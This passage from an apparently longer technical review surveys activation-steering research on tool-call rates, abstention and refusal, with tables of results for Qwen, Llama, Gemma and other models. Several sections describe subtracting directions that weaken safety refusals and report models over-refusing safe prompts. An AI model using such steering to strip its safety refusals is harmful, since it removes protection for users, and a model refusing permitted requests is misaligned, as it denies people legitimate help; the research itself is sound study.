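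The vector also controlled calls to a search engine, a database and an email program, in tests on 100 new pairs of prompts for each tool. Gong and colleagues kept the vector's direction but used separate examples to adjust its length for each tool.

Steering was harder in long agent sessions. Gong and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on simulated customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools and about 5,400 to 15,700 tokens of context. Subtracting the vector stopped 36.7 per cent of calls, and adding it induced calls on 70.0 per cent of turns where the model would have replied in text. Random vectors of the same length stopped 1.5 per cent of calls and induced none.

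The normalised scores could not have predicted this drop, because they measure the logit of only one token, and the model calls a tool only if that logit is higher than every other token's. In the long sessions, adding the vector raised the call token's logit by an average of 19.42, well over twice the gap of 7.17 between the two kinds of matched prompt. It still failed on 30 per cent of turns. Subtracting the vector lowered the logit by 5.55, which was usually too little for another token to overtake it.

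Gong and colleagues repeated the work on six more models, making a new vector for each. The first two columns below come from the matched prompts and the last two from the long sessions.

| Model | Sufficiency | Necessity | Calls stopped | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.97 | 0.71 | 61.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.03 | 1.04 | 36.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.97 | 0.84 | 97.0% | 73.0% |
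| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.84 | 0.61 | 88.4% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.92 | 0.88 | 91.3% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.90 | 0.76 | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 0.81 | 0.72 | 95.5% | 45.0% |

Qwen3-8B had the highest scores on the matched prompts but the lowest share of calls stopped in long sessions, so a developer would have to test a vector in the kind of session where it will run. Stopping calls is also weaker evidence than inducing them, because random vectors can stop calls too. On requests without an explicit command, a random vector at 1.5 times the normal strength stopped 73.8 per cent of Qwen3.5-9B's calls. In the long sessions, random vectors induced no calls in any model.

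### Why the model calls by default

Gong and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B usually called a tool by default and that verbs such as "explore" suppressed this tendency, rather than verbs such as "save" creating it. The average probability of a call was 0.85 with neutral verbs such as "handle" or "process" and 0.004 with verbs such as "explore".

The default came mostly from the part of the prompt that shows how to format a call. Removing that part lowered the probability of a call to almost zero for both kinds of request, while keeping only that part raised it close to 1 for both. The tool description made the model more sensitive to the request. Without the description, "explore" requests still led to a call with a probability of 0.41. The default also required a task, as the model made no calls for empty messages or unrelated questions.

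Gong and colleagues then examined the feed-forward blocks of layers 20 to 23, where the difference between the two kinds of prompt grows fastest. They used transcoders, networks that approximate a block's output as a sum of separate features. Features that were more active on "explore" prompts contributed about twice as much to the difference as those more active on "save" prompts. Many of the "explore" features acted in the opposite direction to the tool-call vector. The vector is therefore largely the reverse of a signal that no tool is needed. They compare this to refusal, where a compact signal also overrides a strong default.

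Switching off five of these features raised the call rate on "explore" prompts from zero to 25.5 per cent. This supports the account but also means that most of the suppression has other sources. The imbalance between the two groups of features was in the same direction in all seven models, with ratios from 1.3 to 3.3.

How often a model calls a tool by default depends as much on the prompt as on the model. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026), a system prompt allowed but did not require tool use. With that prompt, a version of Qwen3-4B called a tool on 7 per cent of questions, and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights did so on 83 per cent.

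### Turning the call rate up and down

Chen and colleagues made their vector without matched prompts. They gave each model a search engine, a calculator and a tool for running Python code, then recorded the probability that its reply to each of a few thousand questions would begin with a tool call. For each type of question, they selected the 10% with the highest probabilities and the 10% with the lowest. The vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations at the last token of the prompt. This method needs no labels, but the vector represents when the model tends to call a tool, which may differ from when it should.

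In tests on five models from the Qwen3, Gemma and gpt-oss families, the vector was added at every token position in one layer. At a strength of −2, all five stopped calling tools. At +2, four of them called a tool on every question and Qwen3-4B did so on 82 per cent. The useful range of strengths depended on the layer. At layer 22 of Qwen3-4B, a strength further from zero always had a larger effect. At layer 27, a strength of −4 suppressed tool calls less than −2 did.

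The same vector suppressed calls to six tools that weren't used to make it, including translation, weather and email. At a strength of −2, it lowered the natural logarithm of the call probability by 20 to 27, and a drop of 20 divides the probability by nearly 500 million. For five of the six tools, it had a larger effect than a vector made for that tool and scaled to the same length. The test covered only suppression, so it doesn't show whether the vector would induce calls to new tools equally well.

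Steering had little effect on which tool the model called. At a strength of +2, Qwen3-4B sent all its calls on factual questions to the search engine and 99 per cent of its calls on maths problems to the calculator. Other directions can change the choice of tool. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) used the difference between the vectors for two tools to switch calls from one to the other, which worked for 56 to 78 per cent of held-out pairs across eight models.

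Steering too strongly produced broken tool calls. At a strength of +3, Qwen3-4B began to write malformed calls in the setting where it was already most inclined to use a tool. At large positive strengths, Gemma-4-E4B and gpt-oss-20b also called tools that did not exist.

Chen and colleagues also connected the models to a working search engine and tested them on PopQA, a set of factual questions about people, places and works. Qwen3-4B answered 29 per cent correctly with no searches and 56 per cent with about 1.1 searches per question. Adding a system prompt that encouraged searching raised accuracy to 58 per cent. Gemma-4-E4B improved from 18 to 44 per cent.

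All the questions in this test came from the tenth of PopQA with the most obscure subjects. Qwen3-4B averaged 1.1 searches per question, so it was looking up nearly everything, and always searching might have done as well. A separate test over the whole range of popularity gives better evidence that steering is selective, because it added more calls on obscure subjects than on famous ones. Chen and colleagues did not compare the vector with a random one or with fine-tuning.

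### Fixing the component instead of adding to it

Addition preserves the differences between questions. Chen and colleagues also tried clamping, which sets the component along the vector to one fixed value c for every question:

h′ = h + (c − h · v̂)v̂

If this component alone determined whether the model called a tool, clamping should control the call rate as well as addition does. Clamping did so in Gemma-4-E4B, where it raised the rate from 1 to 100 per cent as c increased. In Qwen3-4B, clamping raised the rate from 1 to only 16 per cent, while addition raised it to 82 per cent.

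Chen and colleagues suggest that the decision also depends on differences between questions, which clamping erases. A simpler explanation is that clamping moved the activations less. The highest value they tried was three standard deviations above the average, and adding twice the vector may well have moved the activations further.

Directional ablation, the special case where c is zero, raised Gemma's call rate from 37 to 90 per cent, although it might be expected to stop tool calls. The average component was negative, so setting it to zero pushed the model towards calling. This illustrates the problem that zero may not be a neutral value.

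Ablation also made Gemma less selective. In a setting with only a search tool, the unsteered model searched on 95 per cent of questions about obscure subjects and 69 per cent of those about famous ones. After ablation, it searched on 99 and 97 per cent. The component along this direction evidently carries much of the information that the model uses to distinguish the two kinds of question, so a developer who fixes it at one value to control the call rate also removes that information.

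### What happens to the answers when calls stop

*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, tests suppressing tool calls on tasks that need tools to different degrees. The researchers required five models to start each step with a heading such as "Code" or "Search", and steered at the marker that opens the heading. On maths problems, steering cut Llama-3.1-8B's average tool calls per question from 1.93 to 0.35, while its accuracy fell only from 51.0 to 48.3 per cent. Mistral-Small's accuracy fell further, from 76.0 to 65.4 per cent, as its calls almost disappeared. On questions about recent facts, Llama-3.1-8B's calls fell from 2.05 to 1.50 and its accuracy from 56 to 45 per cent.

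The models may have needed a search engine and not a calculator, but missing searches cannot be the only reason they lost accuracy. Mistral-Nemo lost 12 points on the questions about recent facts even though its number of calls hardly changed. Projecting the vector out of the activations increased calls in every model and task, yet accuracy on the maths and recent-fact questions still fell. The steered models used a different prompt format from the baseline, which may account for much of the loss.

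### Knowing that a tool is needed

A steering vector that changes how often a model calls a tool is most useful when the model errs consistently in one direction. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models err this way in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They asked four Qwen3 and Llama models each question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if the model got at least one answer wrong. They then offered a calculator or a search engine and recorded whether the model used it. The models either used a tool they didn't need or failed to use one they needed on 26.5 to 54.0 per cent of arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8 per cent of questions from TruthfulQA.

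Whether a model called the tool too often or too rarely depended on the model and the task. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B made an unnecessary call on 38.2 per cent of problems and missed a necessary one on 3.5 per cent. On TruthfulQA, it made an unnecessary call on 13.2 per cent of questions and missed a necessary one on 17.9 per cent. Llama-3.2-3B made an unnecessary call on 15.0 per cent of the arithmetic problems and missed a necessary one on 39.0 per cent. No fixed steering strength could correct both kinds of error, because steering that adds missing calls also adds unnecessary ones.

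Cheng, Fan and colleagues next trained two linear classifiers, or probes, on the models' activations. One predicted whether the model needed a tool and the other whether it would call one. Both worked reasonably well, although need was harder to predict on TruthfulQA. In the two models they traced question by question, most mismatches were cases where the first probe correctly predicted the need but the model acted otherwise. They call this the knowing-doing gap.

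The two probes also relied on different directions, which were nearly perpendicular in late layers at the last token of the prompt. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-70B, their cosine similarity was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA. A model can therefore contain information about whether it needs a tool without that information having much effect on whether it calls one.

"Knowing" may be too strong a word. A probe learns from labelled examples, so one that predicts need on arithmetic might only be detecting long expressions. Length is useful information about the problem, but detecting it would not show that the model has assessed its own ability. The definition of need is also strict, because one wrong answer in ten is enough to count a tool as necessary.

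Steering along the action probe's direction reversed between 66.2 and 100 per cent of the wrong decisions, depending on the model and task. The researchers already knew that these decisions were wrong and which way to steer, so for a fairer test they let the first probe decide on new questions. If it predicted that the model needed a tool, they forced the model to start a call, and otherwise they blocked the token that opens one. The mismatch rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 41.6 to 9.4 per cent on arithmetic and from 30.5 to 19.9 per cent on TruthfulQA.

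*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) also uses a probe to detect when a tool is needed, but it uses no steering vector. It then starts the model's reply with a suitable sentence, such as one stating that the model can solve the problem directly. This cut tool calls by 38 per cent and lowered accuracy by 1.7 per cent. In both cases the improvement comes from better information about when to call a tool, and steering is only one of several ways a developer can act on that information.

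### Whether a changed decision is a correct one

Besides calling a tool or answering directly, a real agent can usually ask the user for missing details or say that it cannot help. A vector that stops a wrong call may lead to another wrong action. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, measured how often this happens on When2Call, a test with these four options. They made a separate vector for each common type of error and trained a classifier to decide when to apply it.

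In Phi-3.5-mini, the classifier applied a vector to 200 wrong decisions. Of these, 107 became correct, 46 changed to a different wrong action and 47 did not change. The classifier also applied a vector to 93 correct decisions, and 52 of them, more than half, became wrong. The net gain was 55 correct decisions.

In one of their examples, the same change can have all three results. Steering makes the model ask for more information instead of searching for flights. If the user forgot to name a departure city, asking is right. If the user wanted something that no available tool can do, the model should have declined, so asking is still wrong. If the request was complete, the search was correct and steering has introduced an error.

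Some vectors also failed the random-vector control. In Mistral-7B, the intended vector gained 12 decisions, while random vectors gained 29 on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, 5 of 20 random vectors did at least as well as the intended one. The intended vectors beat the controls in the other five models.

For three of those five, Li and Li fixed every setting and pass mark before looking at the test data. Only Qwen3-8B passed. Steering corrected 38 of its 87 errors of the chosen type. It touched only six correct decisions and broke none of them. The results for Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-9B were positive but too uncertain to pass. Li and Li checked only whether the model chose the right kind of action, not whether the resulting call had the right contents or completed the user's task.

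They also compared steering in Qwen3-8B with raising or lowering the scores of the possible actions. Steering produced a net gain of 38 correct decisions, and the simpler method produced 35. Steering changed fewer errors into a different wrong action (14 versus 21), but this difference could be due to chance.

### Steering compared with training

Training might teach a model to recognise when a call is needed, or it might only make the model more or less willing to call. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, separate the two with signal-detection theory, a method from the study of human perception. Let H be the share of cases needing action in which the model acts, and F the share of other cases in which it acts. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

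sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Sensitivity measures how well the model tells the two kinds of case apart. The criterion measures how reluctant the model is to act, with higher values meaning more reluctance.

Dong and colleagues steered five models towards acting and tested them on When2Call. The criterion moved as intended in all five, though in two the effect did not hold up in further checks. Mistral-Small's call rate rose from 37 to 55 per cent, but its accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points. Across the five models, changes in accuracy ranged from −3.8 to +0.5 points. As with the threshold for refusing, moving the criterion improves accuracy only if it was already in the wrong place.

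They then compared two ways of training with LoRA, using yes-or-no questions about physical tools, such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room. In the first, a model learned to imitate a steered copy of itself. This moved the criterion without significantly changing sensitivity, and raised accuracy on new questions by one to five points. In the second, the model learned from the correct answers. This raised sensitivity in all four models tested, and accuracy by 17 to 24 points.

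This is the clearest evidence that training can improve a decision in a way that adding a fixed vector does not. But the questions involved no live tool calls, and the gain in sensitivity did not carry over to other tests, including When2Call. The models had apparently learned about specific subjects in the questions, such as humidifiers, without getting better at judging when to act in general. The shift from training a model to imitate a steered copy of itself did carry over to six other tests, helping where the model had been too reluctant to act and hurting elsewhere.

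*ASA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared steering and LoRA on actual tool calls, using the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. In its steering method, a probe estimates whether the request needs a tool. The method adds the vector if the probe is confident that it does, subtracts the vector if the probe is confident that it does not, and otherwise leaves the activation unchanged. The table gives the reported call rates, along with the sensitivity and criterion calculated from them using Dong and colleagues' formulas.

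| Method | Calls when needed | Calls when not needed | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 11.5% | 14.6% | −0.15 | 1.13 |
| Vector on every request | 36.5% | 50.0% | −0.35 | 0.17 |
| Vector with steering condition | 35.4% | 5.2% | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| LoRA | 58.3% | 45.8% | 0.32 | −0.05 |

Applying the vector to every request made the model much more likely to call tools but no better at distinguishing when one was needed. When the vector was applied only to requests selected by the probe, the model's sensitivity to when a tool was needed rose sharply, and its bias against calling tools stayed almost as strong as without steering. The improvement must come from the probe, since the vector was the same in both cases.

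Wang, Zhou and colleagues mainly report F1, which combines the share of needed tool calls that the model makes with the share of its calls that are needed. LoRA scores 0.57 and conditional steering 0.50. But F1 does not count correct decisions to answer without a tool. Half the test requests needed a tool, so the rates in the table imply that LoRA made the right decision on 56 per cent of requests and conditional steering on 65 per cent.

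The LoRA model was a weak baseline, however. Its decisions were only slightly better than guessing, and 22 per cent of its calls had both a valid format and a permitted tool name, compared with 69 per cent with steering. It was also trained only on the examples used to make the vectors, while the steering method had further labelled examples for its probes. A better-trained LoRA model might well have outperformed steering.

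Neither comparison includes an agent trained specifically to use tools selectively in live sessions. SMART, a 2025 project, trained such agents to avoid unnecessary calls. Chen and colleagues tested their heading-based steering on SMART's test questions, but compared it only with prompting, not with SMART's agents. How steering compares with good training for selective tool use is therefore still unknown.

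Dong and colleagues compared steering with a much simpler method, adding a constant to the score of the answer token. They used 50 labelled examples per test to choose the strength of each method. On tests with a fixed answer token, the constant did as well as steering in 19 of 20 combinations of model and test. Adding a constant requires no access to the model's activations, so a developer who only wants more or fewer tool calls should probably try it first.

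## Saying "I don't know"

Tools help only when a model can look up the missing fact. Otherwise it should say it cannot answer, but models often guess. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *KARL* that conventional training scores "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing.

Not knowing is one of three reasons to abstain that Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) consider in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*. The question may be ambiguous, like asking when the film *Casino Royale* came out, since more than one film has that title. The model may lack the knowledge to answer, as it must when asked about a novel that nobody wrote. Or an answer may conflict with human values, as with the harmful requests that chat models learn to refuse.

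In 2024, Ferrando and colleagues found sparse autoencoder features that distinguish names a model can recall facts about from names it cannot. Steering with these features changed whether the model declined to answer. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues described a mechanism in which the model declines by default and features for familiar names suppress that response. If those features become active for a name the model has learned nothing else about, the model makes up an answer.

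### A direction for each reason

Itai and colleagues built a direction for each of the three reasons from pairs of prompts that differ in one word or phrase. Removing "2006" from a question about the 2006 film *Casino Royale* makes the question ambiguous. Asking who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, an invented title, instead of *Pride and Prejudice* takes the question beyond the model's knowledge. Asking for a tutorial on lock-picking instead of planning meals makes the request harmful. Another language model, Kimi-K3, wrote and checked the pairs.

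For each reason, they computed a difference of means from 64 pairs, using the activation at the last token of the prompt, and scaled it to a length of one. They kept another 128 pairs for testing. Most of the experiments used Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode, and a second language model judged whether each response was an abstention. This gives two rates:

abstention rate = abstentions on the 128 prompts that call for one ÷ 128

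over-abstention rate = abstentions on the 128 answerable prompts ÷ 128

At a steering strength of 16 in the middle layers, adding a direction raised the abstention rate for ambiguous questions and questions about invented things. The rate for harmful requests was already 100 per cent. Subtracting a direction lowered the abstention rate in all three categories. But adding one also raised the over-abstention rate in all three, so these directions, like the refusal vectors, make the model more cautious in general.

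Random directions of the same length had no systematic effect, although Itai and colleagues ran that control only once, compared with three times for the main experiments. At a steering strength of 32, more than 10 per cent of responses in some settings broke down into repetition or similar faults.

Steering changed the model's reasoning as well as its answers. One test question asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, without naming a bill. Qwen3-4B confidently answered 1940. After Itai and colleagues added the ambiguity direction, it reasoned that several pieces of legislation fitted the description and asked which one the user meant. In another example, the unsteered model correctly replied that the Eco Tough-Guys were not a recognised baseball team, but after the researchers subtracted the missing-knowledge direction, it gave a date for one of the team's games.

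### Why matched pairs gave stronger vectors

Earlier work usually took the two sides of the contrast from separate datasets. Itai and colleagues also built vectors this way, for example by comparing questions about a fictional universe with questions people typed into a search engine. At the same length, the vectors from matched pairs had larger effects for all three reasons, and those effects were noticeable even at low strengths.

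Separate datasets differ in topic, length and phrasing, and a difference of means includes these differences. Suppose the part of the vector that controls abstention has length 3 and an unrelated, perpendicular part has length 4. The whole vector then has length 5, so only three fifths of any push goes towards abstention, or 9.6 for a push of strength 16. If matching the prompts shrinks the unrelated part to 1, the whole vector has length √10, or about 3.16, and the same push moves the activation 15.2 towards abstention.

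The comparison favours the matched vectors, though, because the test questions were made the same way as the questions used to build them. A vector built by swapping invented names into real questions may partly encode what such swaps look like, which would help only on test questions made the same way. Itai and colleagues did not test either kind of vector on questions from other sources. They also measured only whether the model abstained, not whether its answers were correct.

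### Effects on the other kinds of abstention

Steering one kind of abstention often affected the others. Subtracting the ambiguity direction made Qwen3-4B abstain less on questions about invented things but hardly affected its refusals of harmful requests. The missing-knowledge and harm directions each affected both other kinds of abstention. In one case, the unsteered model abstained when asked about an invented film character, but when Itai and colleagues subtracted the harm direction, it named an actress who had supposedly played the part.

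The cosines between the most effective directions were 0.16 for ambiguity and missing knowledge, 0.19 for missing knowledge and harm, and 0.09 for ambiguity and harm. These are small, but larger than the cosines between random directions in this model, which are typically within about 0.02 of zero. A developer who subtracts a direction to get fewer needless "I don't know" answers could therefore also weaken the model's safety refusals.

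Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found a much larger overlap. They wrote 213 groups of four prompts. The prompts in each group share a topic and format. One asks about something that does not exist or that nobody can verify, another makes a request the model should refuse for safety, and the other two are answerable versions of these. At the layer where the knowledge and safety directions were most alike, the cosine between them ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 across six models.

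How the two teams chose their prompts may explain much of the difference. Son and colleagues kept a group of four prompts only if all six models refused the two that called for a refusal and answered the other two. Their directions therefore capture the decision to refuse as well as the reason for it. Itai and colleagues sorted prompts by whether the model should abstain, regardless of whether it did, so their missing-knowledge direction may reflect the unfamiliar name more than the decision. This explanation is uncertain because the two teams also used different models and templates.

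The overlap was also lopsided. Son and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish prompts that call for a safety refusal from their answerable versions, and it classified 80 to 86 per cent of the knowledge prompts correctly. A classifier trained on the knowledge prompts was correct on only 58 to 63 per cent of the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

### Changing the reason that the model gives

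Son and colleagues then added each direction while the models read answerable prompts. Adding either one generally made the models refuse more often. The effect was strongest in a version of Llama-3-8B that had been fine-tuned to refuse for both reasons, and weakest in the corresponding version of Gemma-2-9B. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "unfortunately", a method that can miscount them. They did not subtract or ablate the directions, so they tested whether the directions are sufficient to cause refusal but not whether they are necessary for it.

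To separate the decision to refuse from the reason for it, they split each direction into a part that both share and a remainder. Near the end of the network, the shared part favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the two directions favoured "presently" for missing knowledge and "illegal" and "privacy" for safety. Adding only the knowledge remainder made the model give a lack of information as its reason for refusing, while adding the safety remainder made it mention safety.

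Son and colleagues illustrate this change of reason with only one matched pair of prompts, so it is unclear how reliably it happens. It is consistent with Khindkar and Povarova's finding that the direction a developer adds affects the wording of a refusal. The reason matters because a user might rephrase an ambiguous question or look elsewhere for a missing fact, but would probably do neither if told the request was unsafe.

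### Pushing every input

A steering vector can greatly change how often a model abstains. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a vector for Gemma 3 27B, made by contrasting two sets of questions, those where the model was much more confident in its best answer than in abstaining and those where it was not. The model abstained on 66.5 per cent of questions when steered as far as possible towards low confidence, and on 7.0 per cent when steered as far as possible towards high confidence. As with refusals and tool calls, though, steering at a constant strength affects every question alike.

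In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) measured the harm this does on mathematics problems. Their benchmark has 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, made by removing necessary information or adding a contradiction. For example, one variant asks how many licence plates can be made with two different letters that must also be the same, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 1,170.

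A linear probe on Llama's activations nevertheless classed this problem as unsolvable. Xiros and colleagues trained two probes for each model, one to predict whether a problem was solvable and another to predict whether the model would treat it as solvable. The second probe's output differed more than the first's between cases where the model invented a solution and cases where it abstained. This resembles the gap between needing a tool and calling one. Here too, the first probe may be detecting something simpler than solvability, such as signs that someone has edited the problem.

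They steered Qwen3-4B-Instruct towards abstaining, using the two probes' directions and a combination of them. The unsteered model abstained on 1 per cent of solvable problems. Strong constant steering along the second direction or the combination raised that to roughly 60 to 80 per cent.

### Steering only where a probe detects a problem

Xiros and colleagues then made the steering depend on the first probe. Let p be the probability that the probe assigns at the current token. The steering strength becomes:

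strength = m if p is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise

The paper describes p as a sign that the model can solve the problem, but in its worked examples a high probe score predicts that the problem is unsolvable. The second reading makes more sense, because the method would then steer the model towards abstaining only when there seems to be no solution.

With this steering condition, Qwen3-4B-Instruct abstained on few solvable problems and still abstained more often on unsolvable ones. The combined direction worked best in this model, while the first probe's direction alone worked best in the larger Qwen3-30B. The test on solvable problems used 280 samples from a benchmark with only 313 such problems, so many of them were probably also used to train the probe. The condition might work less well on new problems.

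The method failed in two other models, Gemma 4 31B and Llama-3.1-8B. Steering moved their activations as intended but did not change how often they abstained, with or without the condition. A probe can therefore find a direction that predicts abstention but does not influence it.

Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) give fuller figures for a similar method in *Dr. No*. They identified sparse autoencoder features that were more active when a model correctly abstained, and others that were more active when it correctly answered. They then added the directions of the top three abstention features and subtracted those of the answering features. They set the steering strength according to how active the abstention features already were, so the model was steered little or not at all on questions that did not activate them.

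The table gives their results for Qwen3.5-2B, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems that they had not used to find the features.

| Method | Solvable problems answered correctly | Unsolvable problems declined |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 71.3% | 71.0% |
| Prompt encouraging abstention | 67.5% | 82.4% |
| Threshold on the model's token probabilities | 68.9% | 84.9% |
| Conditional feature steering | 69.2% | 88.2% |

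Conditional steering lost only 2.1 percentage points on solvable problems and gained 17.2 on unsolvable ones, a far better tradeoff than Xiros and colleagues got from constant steering. However, rejecting answers the model had assigned low probabilities did nearly as well and requires no access to the activations. On MuSiQue, where a question may require several facts from different passages, steering gave a slightly worse balance than not steering.

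The method gave smaller gains in LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images. On one benchmark, it raised correct abstention from 33.2 to 50.3 per cent but lowered correct answers from 37.5 to 31.5 per cent. It helped most when the question did not fit the image or the answer options did not fit the question. When the right answer was missing from the options, a probability threshold worked better.

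The prompt can also determine whether such a vector works. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested models on simulated physics videos, some of which hid the outcome. Adding a vector for missing evidence to Qwen3-VL-8B raised abstention on answerable videos from 11 to 54 per cent when the prompt explicitly allowed "I don't know". Without that permission, abstention rose only from 0 to 1 per cent. The prompt mattered less in a Gemma model and made no difference to the steered abstention rate in LLaVA-Video.

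### Reading a direction without adding it

As with tool calls, a system can act on a signal inside the model without steering, by replacing the answer with "I don't know" whenever the signal is strong enough. *You Only Pass Once* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with training.

Their task was to judge whether a passage contained enough information to answer a question. They used four datasets, each with 2,000 labelled examples for development and 2,000 for testing, and half of the questions in each were answerable. They used one dataset to compute d, the difference between the mean activations for passages with and without enough information. They then scored each new activation h with the dot product d · h and used a threshold on that score to decide whether to answer. They also trained two systems to make the same judgment, one with LoRA and the other with a small network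 that edits the activations. The table shows the share of correct judgments by Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Tested on the same dataset | Tested on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Scoring with a fixed direction | 82.5% | 80.2% |
| Training a network that edits activations | 84.2% | 67.8% |
| LoRA | 91.2% | 68.9% |

LoRA was the best method on the dataset it was trained on, but on the others it did worse than simply asking the model. After training on RepLiQA, it was right on 99.7 per cent of that dataset but only 69.4 per cent of SQuAD 2.0. The direction from RepLiQA scored 95.2 per cent on RepLiQA and 83.7 per cent on SQuAD 2.0. Luo and colleagues conclude that the trained systems had learned characteristics of their source dataset along with the judgment. They found the same pattern in three other models.

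Some of this gap may come from the procedure. For each new dataset, Luo and colleagues reset the direction's threshold to the median score of unlabelled questions, but they made no such adjustment for LoRA. A median threshold works well when exactly half the questions are answerable, which a developer could not normally assume. If LoRA still ranked the questions fairly well but classed too few or too many as answerable, resetting its threshold would have recovered some of the loss.

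The direction's advantage over asking the model also depended on the dataset. On SQuAD 2.0, both methods scored 85.6 per cent. The largest gains came on two versions of MuSiQue, where asking the model scored only 58.9 and 53.5 per cent.

These results concern only detection and do not show that adding the direction to the activations would transfer equally well. A detector can also become less accurate when the model changes. Luo and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the direction ranked a sufficient context above an insufficient one 96.2 per cent of the time, but this fell to 81.1 per cent after LoRA training on a separate reasoning task. A small network trained to reconstruct the original activations from the altered ones restored the figure to 96.2 per cent without new labels.

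### Training that holds up on new questions

Luo and colleagues used fairly simple training, on one dataset at a time. Gao and colleagues show that the training method greatly affects how well abstention transfers.

R-Tuning, an established method, changes the training answer to "I don't know" for questions the model is uncertain about, then fine-tunes the model on them. Reinforcement learning instead has the model try each question several times and rewards the better responses. A common scheme gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, then compares each response's score with the average for that question.

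This scheme can teach a model to abstain too much. Suppose it makes a group of eight attempts at a hard question, giving six wrong answers and abstaining twice. The average reward is −0.75, so both abstentions score above average and training makes abstaining more likely. Gao and colleagues found that groups with only wrong answers and abstentions were, early in training, the most common of the groups that teach a model when to abstain. The model could end up abstaining on everything, at which point all the responses in a group receive the same reward and the model stops learning.

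KARL, their alternative, rewards abstention only if none of the model's attempts is correct. Otherwise, it penalizes abstaining as much as a wrong answer. KARL also trains the model in two stages. In the first, it rewards only correct answers on part of the data, so that the model learns to answer what it can before it learns when to abstain.

Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and also tested it on three datasets it had not trained on. Each table cell gives the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers, in that order.

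| Test questions | Prompting only | R-Tuning | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 24.8 / 56.8 / 18.4 | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 71.6 / 1.3 / 27.1 | 55.4 / 35.9 / 8.7 | 67.9 / 23.5 / 8.6 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 55.8 / 0.3 / 43.9 | 27.9 / 65.6 / 6.5 | 57.7 / 32.8 / 9.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (multiple choice) | 81.7 / 0.3 / 18.0 | 10.3 / 87.8 / 1.9 | 80.0 / 9.1 / 10.9 |

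R-Tuning transferred badly. On ARC-Challenge, the model abstained on 87.8 per cent of questions, although it had answered 81.7 per cent correctly with prompting alone. KARL transferred much better. On BioASQ, wrong answers fell from 43.9 to 9.5 per cent and correct answers rose slightly, so the model must have abstained mostly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

This is strong evidence that fine-tuned abstention can persist when the subject and format change. It does not show how training compares with steering, because Gao and colleagues tested no steering method and Hasanov and colleagues tested no fine-tuned model. The KARL results also cover abstention only for missing knowledge, since all the test questions had answers.

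Models may need separate training to abstain for other reasons. *TIAR* (2026), which presents another reinforcement-learning method, includes results for Llama-3.1-8B after R-Tuning. The model abstained on 95.7 per cent of questions whose answers nobody knows, but on only 60.7 per cent of those with missing context and 45.6 per cent of those with a false premise.

Fine-tuning for one kind of abstention can interfere with another, as steering can. Son and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B first to admit ignorance and then to refuse unsafe requests. On TriviaQA, its wrong answers fell from 19.6 to 8.8 per cent, while its correct answers fell by less than one percentage point, to 67.5 per cent. When they reversed the order, correct answers dropped to 43.6 per cent, and the model refused 84.2 per cent of safe prompts in a test set, compared with 32.4 per cent under the original order.

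Developers can adjust how cautious a model becomes by changing its reward for abstaining during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this reward directly controls the balance between accuracy and made-up answers. Each new reward setting requires another training run, unlike a change in steering strength.

Training can also specify what the model should say after it declines. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes how a small Qwen model learned to abstain and then ask a useful question or name the missing information. Itai and colleagues' steered model did something similar when it asked which bill the user meant, but their steering method did not specify that reply.

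## Refusing only on chosen subjects

A refusal vector added at a fixed strength makes a model refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones. Developers usually need a model to refuse only certain kinds of request. For example, a legal assistant should decline questions about diet, and a general chatbot should decline to write hate speech but still discuss religion. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) proposed adding the refusal vector only when a request belongs to a chosen class, a method called conditional activation steering (CAST).

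### A second vector that recognises the request

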